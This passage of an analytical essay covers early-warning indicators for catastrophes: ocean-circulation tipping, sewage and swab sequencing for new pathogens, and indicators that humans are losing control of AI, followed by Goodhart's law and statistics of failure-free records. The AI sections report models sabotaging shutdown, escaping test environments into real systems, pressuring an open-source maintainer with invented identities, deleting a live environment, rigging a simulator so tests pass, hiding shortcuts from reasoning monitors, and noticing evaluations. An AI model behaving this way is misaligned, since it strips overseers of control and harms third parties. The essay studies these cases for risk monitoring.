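Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, repeated the calculation with different proxies, datasets and ways of filling gaps. The predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Boers, a co-author, had reported the signs of declining stability in 2021. The result shows that the historical record cannot provide a useful date, but not that the circulation is safe or that the earlier signs were false.

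Studies based on physical models also disagree about the danger. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen et al., 2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a climate model by slowly adding fresh water. It identified the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic as a more specific warning sign. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025) examined 34 climate models and found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going even under extreme warming.

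The freshwater sign may turn out to be the better indicator, but it comes from understanding how this particular circulation works. Critical slowing down can be used without knowing what is pushing a system towards its threshold. The user still needs to know that a threshold exists, which quantity will slow down near it, and that the system approaches the threshold slowly compared with how fast it recovers from disturbances. An office could apply this method to the Atlantic because oceanographers had already worked out that the circulation there might tip.

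### Sequencing everything

Disease surveillance is a more direct way to look for an unidentified danger. Laboratories usually test for pathogens they already know. A PCR test, for example, uses probes that bind only to the genome of a chosen pathogen, so it often misses a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* breaks all the genetic material in a sample into short fragments and sequences them, whatever their source. Each fragment's sequence is called a read.

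The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), renamed SecureBio Detection in March 2026, uses this method on sewage and nasal swabs in the United States. Its main worry is a "stealth" pandemic. *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* (Kaufman, 2024) describes a virus like HIV that spreads much faster, perhaps through the air. The first people to fall ill might live far apart, and nobody would connect their cases. Much of the population could be infected before doctors noticed a cluster.

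After reading all the fragments, researchers still have to work out which ones are dangerous. Kaufman, who co-leads the project, describes several ways to search them, each relying on a different assumption.

| What the computer looks for | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Reads that match a known human virus | The pathogen is already in the database |
| Reads in which part of a known virus joins something unexpected | Someone modified a known virus and left a detectable join |
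| Known sequences that are becoming more common | The pathogen resembles something known and is spreading |
| Any short sequence that is growing exponentially | The pathogen is spreading, and there are enough data to see it |
| Sequences that don't belong in the sample | Researchers know what normally belongs there |

Growth in any sequence comes closest of these to a warning sign that doesn't depend on the cause. The computer divides the reads into strings of a fixed length, called *k-mers*, and counts each string every week. A string that appears 3 times, then 6, 12 and 24, may belong to something that is spreading, even if no database contains it. This method would be the hardest for an attacker to evade, because a pandemic has to grow. But it needed more data than the project had in 2024, and seasonal colds also grow exponentially for a while, so people would still have to identify each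 growing sequence.

The project's main working method at that time was the search for unexpected joins. In simulated data, it flagged 71 percent as many reads as a perfect detector would have. When the researchers added virus particles carrying three modified HIV-derived genomes to real sewage, the figure was between 79 and 89 percent. The method had also found three engineered sequences that the researchers had not added. All came from HIV, and the one Kaufman describes was a common laboratory tool that had probably contaminated the sample. These are good results for the kind of modification tested, but they are little evidence of how well the method would detect a pathogen designed without a join, or one that evolved naturally.

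### How many people are infected before an alarm

Sewage covers a whole city in one sample, but very little of its genetic material comes from human viruses. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how the researchers estimate what this means for detection. They work out RA(1%), the fraction of reads that come from a virus when 1 percent of people are infected, and use it to calculate how much sequencing they need. If the fraction rises in proportion to infections and an alarm requires *m* reads, the number to sequence is

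*N* = *m* ÷ (RA(1%) × percentage infected)

Kaufman estimates that if 1 percent of people caught COVID in the past week, about one read in ten million would come from the virus. Suppose an alarm needs 20 such reads and should go off when 0.1 percent of people have caught the virus in the past week. Then *N* is 20 ÷ (10⁻⁷ × 0.1), or two billion reads. At his price of about $900 per billion, that costs about $1,800 per sample. Influenza is ten to a hundred times rarer in sewage, so the same test would cost between $18,000 and $180,000 per sample.

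The estimates of how early such systems would raise an alarm therefore vary with the virus, the kind of sample and the budget.

| System | Infected before an alarm | Out of each million people | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO sewage pilot, for a virus shed like influenza | About 2% of people in monitored areas | 20,000 | $3 million grant |
| System that Kaufman describes | Under 0.1% of the population | 1,000 | About $10 million |
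| Proposed sewage sampling from aircraft at six US airports | 0.04% of air travellers | 400 | $10 million |
| Proposed nasal swabs at 20 US airports | 0.015% of air travellers | 150 | $44 million |

The first figure is the NAO's April 2025 estimate for the pilot it was then expanding, with three large sequencing runs a week. The two airport figures come from Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, which proposes a national system for the United States. All four figures come from models rather than from detecting a real outbreak of a new pathogen. They also count different people. Travellers may catch a new virus earlier than their neighbours, so it may reach 0.015 percent of travellers before it reaches 0.015 percent of a country.

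If infections doubled every week, a system that raised the alarm at 0.1 percent would do so about a month before one that raised it at 2 percent. That month could greatly affect whether governments can contain an outbreak. Infections would also double during each week spent transporting and analyzing samples. SecureBio (2026) reports a record of seven days from collecting a sample to notifying a local health department, and the organization hopes to reach five days and eventually three.

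The same update describes a success that looks far better than anything in the table. The network found measles in sewage from an area with more than a million people, where only one person was infected. But measles is a known virus, so the computer only had to recognise it. One success also doesn't show how often the method works. The network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, but SecureBio points out that to work out the success rate, it would have to find out how many other monitored areas had cases that it missed.

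Nasal swabs can contain a much larger share of viral material than sewage, but a small sample may include nobody who is infected. Kaufman estimates that with swabs from 200 people, of whom 1 percent caught COVID in the past week, one sequencing read in 5,000 would come from the virus, 2,000 times the share in sewage. But if one person in 1,000 carries the virus, a random group of 200 has an 82 percent chance of including no carriers. Researchers would need about 3,000 swabs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, which would take 100 hours at the 30 swabs an hour that Kaufman reports. SecureBio had collected over 16,000 swabs in Boston by March 2026.

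Aircraft sewage may offer a compromise. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) explains that detection can depend less on whose waste is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. In early results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads from aircraft sewage than from city sewage.

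### What happens after an alarm

A flagged sequence may have an innocent explanation. In November 2025 the network found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The sequence didn't match circulating strains, but it exactly matched a vaccine used outside the United States, so the most likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. The researchers could settle this quickly because someone had already sequenced that vaccine. Neither a new pathogen nor a harmless virus that nobody had described would have such a match.

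As the network grew, its human reviewers risked having more flagged reads than they could check. SecureBio now uses AI models to handle the clear cases, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80 percent. That leaves them more time for the difficult cases, but experts still have to judge whether a strange sequence is dangerous.

Someone also has to decide how to respond to a warning. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a detector finding an unexpected respiratory virus in the sewage of three large American cities. Its sequence differs by 15 percent from known influenza strains, and an AI system flags it as a possible new threat, but nobody is known to be ill. Closing airports would be very expensive if the virus is harmless, and waiting for patients to appear would waste the early warning. The center warns that without agreed responses, governments may end up with "an expensive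 data generator", so it wants them to agree on their responses while they build the detectors.

Metagenomic surveillance requires less prior knowledge of the danger than the other methods here, at least within biology. It can work without anyone knowing which pathogen will come, who will release it or what symptoms it will cause. The danger must still have genetic material that sequencing can read, and infected people must shed it where someone is collecting samples. A toxin has no genes of its own to detect, and a virus that began spreading in a country without sequencing would go undetected until infected travellers reached a country that had it.

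## Indicators that humans are losing control of AI

Sequencing sewage can detect new pathogens because researchers know what broad kind of danger to look for, even though they don't know which virus will come. The imagined government office could likewise assume that a catastrophe might come from AI systems escaping human control. It would then know which companies and computers to look at, and it could test the same model thousands of times, which is impossible with a civilisation. But this focus would leave it unable to notice an asteroid, a famine or a natural plague, and it may still miss a catastrophe that involves AI but none of the behaviour on its list.

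### Artificial canaries

In an article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed early warning signs for AI, which he compared to canaries in coal mines. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. Chatbots have answered complex questions for several years, but people still disagree about what danger this should have indicated.

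Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose the warning signs:

1. Experts from several fields list the milestones that AI would have to reach before some event.
2. They draw a map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that progress has to pass through.

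Suppose the event is large-scale manipulation of voters. People who run online influence campaigns might say that their bots fail because voters notice they are talking to a machine and stop replying. Language experts would then map the abilities a bot needs to keep a conversation going. If many of those abilities depend on one that AI still lacks, that one is the canary, or early warning sign, and regulators can follow research on it.

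Cremer and Whittlestone also applied the method to AI that matches an average adult at economically useful mental tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts and drew the map themselves as an illustration. They identified three candidate indicators from the map: representing concepts separately from particular examples, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that aren't directly visible, such as intentions.

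These canaries would be hard to base an alarm on, because there is no agreed test for when an AI system has "flexible memory". On the map, mathematical reasoning depends on the ability to represent concepts separately. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, so either they gained that ability some time ago or the map was wrong, and nobody can say when the alarm should have gone off.

The method also requires someone to name the event first, and it assumes that the canary appears early enough for people to respond before the event. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge both limits and add that a good map of what AI lacks could help people build what is missing.

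In 22 interview transcripts from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed milestones that would change their minds about AI taking over AI research. Coding ability came up eight times. Two participants mentioned companies keeping their best models for internal use, which would make the other warning signs harder for outsiders to observe.

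Milestones like these show that AI is becoming more capable, but a capable system may still be under control. More recent indicator sets therefore focus on how systems behave.

### Seven behaviours and six levels

Intelligence agencies use a method called "indications and warning" to watch for threats such as an invasion. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They use "indicator" for a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and "indication" for documented evidence that it has. Their seven indicators are:

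- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply;
- deception;
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get round human control;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation;
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour while a system is in use.

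Some of the evidence comes from simple systems. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour.

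Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed the framework through four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises. It sorts the evidence into levels:

| Level | What it takes, in short |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
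| 3 | Consistent patterns across real uses; two or more indicators in the same system; behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In February 2026 they took no position on the current level, but events that summer gave them real cases to rate. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, covers three sets of incidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which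 its Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a test. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

The think tank rated these cases as Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases shared one indicator, acquiring resources without permission. But by its own analysis, the British case also involved deception and manipulation, which brings its total to three indicators. The description of Level 3 includes cases with two indicators, and the description of Level 4 includes cases with three. OpenAI also disclosed that earlier models had given up at the same obstacle in the test environment, which looks like the growing sophistication described at Level 3.

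Whether Level 2 is correct depends on whether a case must meet all the conditions for a higher level or only one. The descriptions don't make this clear, because they join some conditions with "and/or" and others with semicolons. If Level 4 requires measurable harm, the British case doesn't qualify, because the institute found no evidence of any. Level 3 is harder to rule out. Two careful analysts could report different levels from the same facts, a problem similar to the one Cremer and Kemp complained about in definitions of existential risk.

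The incidents also show that important cases can be very rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so they would barely have changed an average score for Claude's behaviour. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not publish its findings until the end of July, after the Hugging Face incident.

Asking a model about its values would not necessarily have helped either. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude published a software package under a name it had found in some setup instructions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude had already reasoned that this would be an actual attack if it happened on the real internet, and had called it "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

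### Traces that outsiders can observe

Companies have the best records of what their systems do, but an office might not be able to rely on them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for evidence that outsiders could collect, mostly from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and considered two kinds of threat. One is an agent that escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. The other is an agent that an institution has deliberately given wide access and that goes beyond what its operators intended.

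They rated 12 observable traces by how feasible it is to collect them and how much they would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI disobeys, manipulates or pursues its own goal | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the providers that run large models | Medium | High |
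| Plausible explanations that hide how much a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of a system | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and signs of unapproved AI use | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
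| Information about AI suppliers and their security | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical patterns in the infrastructure that agents use | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements made after a twelve-week project, not measured error rates. Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated the framework on real incidents, because none had been confirmed.

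Only two traces rate high on both counts. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already used one of them, published conversations, to document hundreds of incidents. But people tend to publish striking conversations, and the number of reports will probably grow as more people use AI. If reports doubled from 200 to 400 while the number of conversations tripled, the rate of bad behaviour would have fallen by a third. Only the companies have the figures the office would need to work out the rate. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions of loss of control encourage people to raise false alarms over lesser events.

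The incidents reported that summer were an early, informal check on the list. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, and Anthropic found its cases in private logs, but some of the behaviour left evidence outside the companies. The package that Claude published was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection with the test. The attack on the open-source project was visible to its maintainer, who was the target. This fits Bollinger and colleagues' conclusion that public sources can add to other evidence but are not enough on their own to detect loss of control in real time.

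Some consider a trusted AI agent inside an institution a more urgent threat than an AI that escapes, because it requires no ability that AI lacks today. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had not escaped, and tests before release might not have revealed the problem, because it arose from the setting in which people used the agent.

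An auditor could look for hazardous conditions before anything goes wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight. For example, an agent may have more permissions than its task needs, act faster than its overseers can intervene, or become so embedded in other systems that nobody can safely switch it off. The auditor could check for all of these without knowing what the agent will do, but would still have to learn from experience how often they lead to harm.

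### A score for each model

Behaviour in tests is easier to count than behaviour in the world. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combine 29 tests into one score for each model. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control:

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

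| Factor | Aspects measured |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Awareness of the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

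A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.112. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The most capable models did not always score highest, partly because models that recognised a monitor did not necessarily act against it. Models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation and 0.21 for sabotage.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failure by building 20 scenarios with 20 versions each and running the models through all 400 in contained simulations. They counted a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a separate AI monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, which is high, but with 13 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

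The result is useful because the short tests take far fewer resources than the long simulations. But the researchers built each scenario from the same aspects that the tests measure, and in some scenarios the model's instructions encourage the misbehaviour. The study therefore shows that one kind of artificial test predicts another. Its 13 models do not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5, which were involved in the real incidents, so it can't show whether high scores would have predicted those incidents.

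Multiplying the factors makes sense if a model that lacks any one of them is fairly safe, but a mistake in one factor then distorts the whole score. If the model in the example behaved better in tests than elsewhere and got 0.1 for motive instead of 0.4, its score would fall to 0.028, lower than that of any model in the study.

### When every system does as it is told

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions. They compare the latter to the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded control of property and speech to a party that many had at first supported. Yet all seven of their indicators concern badly behaved systems. If people gradually handed over their decisions to AI systems that all followed instructions, the world could stay at Level 0 until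 people had no influence left. Huang and colleagues' score could also be close to zero, since the systems would have no misaligned motive.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen as AI systems become more capable than human experts in one area after another. They suggest measuring human influence separately in each part of society:

- in the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision;
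- in culture, how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are;
- in politics, how complex legislation is (as a proxy for whether humans can understand it), what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

These are research proposals, and nobody appears to have turned them into regular measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It says studies over time might then detect the process before the worst effects, but warns that people could cede authority before anyone noticed the small losses leading up to it.

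Some of the proposed metrics are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of a bank's lending decisions. If the directors understand the lending rules and change them when they dislike the results, people are still in control. At another bank, AI makes 10 percent of the decisions, but these are the largest loans and nobody dares to overrule it. The second bank has lost more control, although its figure is lower. Complex legislation is also an unreliable sign, since tax codes were already too long for most citizens to understand before AI.

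Measuring how people respond to AI would be more informative. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and gradually transfer authority they never meant to give up. If a manager approves 98 percent of an AI system's recommendations, the system may be very good or the manager may have stopped reading them. An auditor could find out which by planting errors in the recommendations. A manager who catches only 2 out of 20 is no longer supervising the system. This test would work for decisions with a clear right answer, but less well for questions such as how a country should spend its money.

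Even a good metric might never show an alarming change from one quarter to the next, so the office would have to compare each reading with one from a fixed year, as with a slow loss of expected value. Someone would also have to decide what level is too low. A low reading would not show whether the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human influence as a number between 0 and 1, only as conceptual shorthand, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence.

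The trend might also stop by itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume unhindered technological progress and leave out the society around it. Courts or voters might well refuse to hand over some decisions. This is a good reason not to extrapolate a decline in human influence to zero, but the decline still needs to be measured, because people can only refuse to give up more influence if they notice they are losing it.

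### Goodhart's law

AI developers can train their systems on the measures that an office would like to watch, whereas counting grain stocks doesn't change them. Goodhart's law describes what tends to follow: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping power cuts rare and for passing regular simulation tests. Most power cuts on this grid are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. If the grid used to have 40 power cuts a year, 36 of them protective, it would now have four and a perfect test record, but it would be much closer to a catastrophic blackout.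 An office that used either power cuts or test results as its indicator would report a great improvement.

An agent that acted at random could hardly do this much damage, since it would struggle to write code that anyone accepted. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence. A designer can correct any one loophole after finding it, but there are too many to list in advance, which is close to Osogami's point about the causes of catastrophe. They also prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

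bits of information ≥ *D*(*V*, *W*) ÷ *p*

*V* is the lowest acceptable performance, and *W* is roughly what a very capable agent would achieve with a randomly chosen goal. *D* measures how far apart they are, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and *W*. The last term, *p*, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. If *V* is 0.5 and *W* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits, which would take at least that many yes-or-no judgements.

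The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since anyone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in another is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value and argue that the requirement can remain enormous, but they leave other kinds of generalisation open. The proof describes the mechanism precisely but doesn't show how likely it is in current systems. It also doesn't establish the much stronger "extinction-level" Goodhart's law, under which almost any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued far enough.

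*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) provides direct evidence of the milder version. It describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning. However, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

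Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report from several experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

People also respond to targets. If a government restricted any company whose systems reached Level 3, the company would have a reason to describe two related incidents as isolated, or to disclose less about both. Disclosures about the three sets of incidents that summer varied widely in detail, and the Institute for Security and Technology asked what a standard disclosure should contain.

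### Keeping an indicator useful

The most direct way to deal with Goodhart's law is to keep some indicators out of training. Google cites its accident to show why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this rule give up an easy way to make the reasoning look better, but they can still use it as evidence about what the model is doing.

Researchers can also train on one measure and check the result on another. Huang and colleagues trained one model against its worst motives, then tested it on the 400 simulated cases. Its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 percent, and to 22 percent when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from that model. This is better evidence of real improvement than a lower score on the original tests would be, although both measures are artificial.

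A measure can become a target even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, all equally dangerous, and a private test wrongly passes a dangerous version 10 percent of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the company releases a version that passed, it has selected one that the test got wrong. An office would therefore need to know how many versions the company tested, as well as the result for the one it released.

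Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard a system optimises, for example by keeping it close to an earlier model or stopping its training early. They prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information about human preferences can produce better results than having no AI, if the limit is right. The proof doesn't show how to find that limit. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same difficulty choosing how much weight to give an AI's impact. A stricter limit also makes the system less useful, so companies have a reason to relax it.

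Another approach is to rely on records that the monitored system cannot change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists, among its hazardous conditions, monitoring tools that the system under evaluation can influence, as the grid agent influenced its simulator. Cloud providers' records of network traffic would be harder for an agent to alter than its own account of its work. Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies and funded from outside the industry. It would start with public sources and work with government AI safety institutes to reach private data. Many of the most revealing records belong to companies that have no duty to share them, so the body would probably need a law giving it access before it could use its best indicators.

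## Testing an indicator before any catastrophe has happened

Even if a law opened every company's records, the imagined government office would not know whether its indicators worked. People normally test an indicator on past cases. A hospital can try a new scan on patients whose condition doctors already know, then count how many sick patients it detects and how many healthy ones it wrongly flags. Ecologists tested critical slowing down in much the same way, using records from many lakes, and it often did no better than chance. There are no past existential catastrophes, so nobody can count how many an indicator would have detected.

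False alarms are hard to count too. If the office had raised an alarm during the Cuban missile crisis, the absence of nuclear war over the following year would have made the alarm look false, even though the danger may have been real and humanity may have been lucky.

Waiting for more data does little to show which risk estimate is right. Suppose one office puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 per quarter and another puts it at 1 in 20,000. The probability of forty years without a catastrophe is 92 percent under the first estimate and 99 percent under the second, so such a period favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.07 to 1. An extinction would favour the first by ten to one, but no one would survive to use that evidence. An office therefore has to look for indirect evidence in clean records, humanity's long survival, near misses and theoretical models.

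### Clean records

Doctors often have to judge the risk of something that hasn't happened yet. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

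If each patient has the same risk *p*, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others, the chance that *n* patients all come through unharmed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains, the upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance suitably small. For a 95 percent limit, the chance is 0.05:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

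The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember 3/*n* whenever they read that an operation has had no complications. The approximation works for more than about 30 patients. For the hospital's 100 patients, the limit is 3 percent, because if the true risk were that high, all 100 would avoid complications only about one time in twenty.

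| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at one trial per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 750,000 years |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with a single failure. People can run that many trials on an AI model, but not on a civilisation. Under Osogami's plan to raise an agent's action limit after a long clean record, regulators who wanted to rule out that failure rate would need 3 million clean runs before each increase.

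Small tests can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's models reached real systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs that the company reviewed. Someone who checked only 10,000 similar runs would have had a 65 percent chance of finding no such failure. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model run 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the search for failures was less thorough. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. They may notice far fewer if an AI system conceals what it does.

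*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper limit as the risk itself, though cautious, can backfire when people use the number to make decisions. Suppose one hazard has had 100 trials without the harmful event and another has had 10,000, giving upper limits of 3 percent and 0.03 percent. An office that ranked hazards by these limits would spend its money on the one with fewer trials, which could easily be the less dangerous. The paper recommends using everything known about a hazard and keeping the full range of uncertainty. That is good advice for surgeons, who have long experience of similar operations. It is harder to follow when informed people start from estimates as far apart as 0.12 and 20 percent, as the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did.

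### Linked trials and changing conditions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers run an AI model 1,000 times in each of 3,000 situations and see no failures. If whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the situation, the testers learn about as much from these three million trials as they would from 3,000, so they can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

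Failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A self-driving car may enter driving conditions that cause one mistake after another, a first failure may corrupt a program's internal state, or a system's surroundings may become steadily more stressful. They calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justifiably have, after a test, that a system was reliable enough, allowing for some doubt about whether the trials were independent. In some cases, this confidence eventually fell as failure-free trials accumulated, and a record with a few failures would have justified more confidence.

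In an invented example, a program must fail less than once in 1,000 trials. An assessor is 90 percent sure that it fails independently about once in 10,000 trials, which meets the requirement. The other possibility, at 10 percent, is that it works perfectly for very long periods and then fails continuously for long periods, failing 1 percent of the time overall. Such a program has a 99 percent chance of completing any practical test without a failure.

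| Clean trials so far | Chance of this record if the program is acceptable | Chance if its failures cluster | Confidence that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% | 77% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 99% | 31% |

After 30,000 trials, an acceptable program should probably have failed about three times. One isolated failure would reassure the assessor, because an unacceptable program's failures come in long runs. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence from other evidence. They also find that wrongly assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so it doesn't always make a system look safer than it is.

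The danger of nuclear war may well be concentrated in a few crises in which many things go wrong at once, separated by long quiet periods. Decades of peace would then be weak evidence about what happens in a crisis.

Failure rates also change with conditions, so *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, estimates a separate rate for each kind of situation. Suppose an AI system has had three million clean trials, but only 3,000 of them simulated a crisis. The upper limit on its failure rate in crises is then 1 in 1,000. If half of next year's decisions are made in a crisis, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit the full record seems to support.

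A new version of a system raises the same problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a method for applying part of an old record to a new version or environment, but the assessor needs separate evidence about how the old and new failure rates are related. The paper also notes that testing in use can't demonstrate extremely high reliability by itself. Companies release new AI models every few months, so a record of three million failure-free trials may be for a model that few people still use.

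### Humanity's survival so far

The longest clean record that anyone has is humanity's own. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together. The oldest fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

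*P*(survival) = *e*^(−μ*t*)

At a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year (about 1 in 14,000), μ*t* is 13.8 and the chance of lasting 200,000 years is one in a million. At one in 100 million per year, survival is almost certain. Humanity's survival is therefore evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, by a factor of about a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a less strict bound, the rate at which the chance of surviving that long is one in ten.

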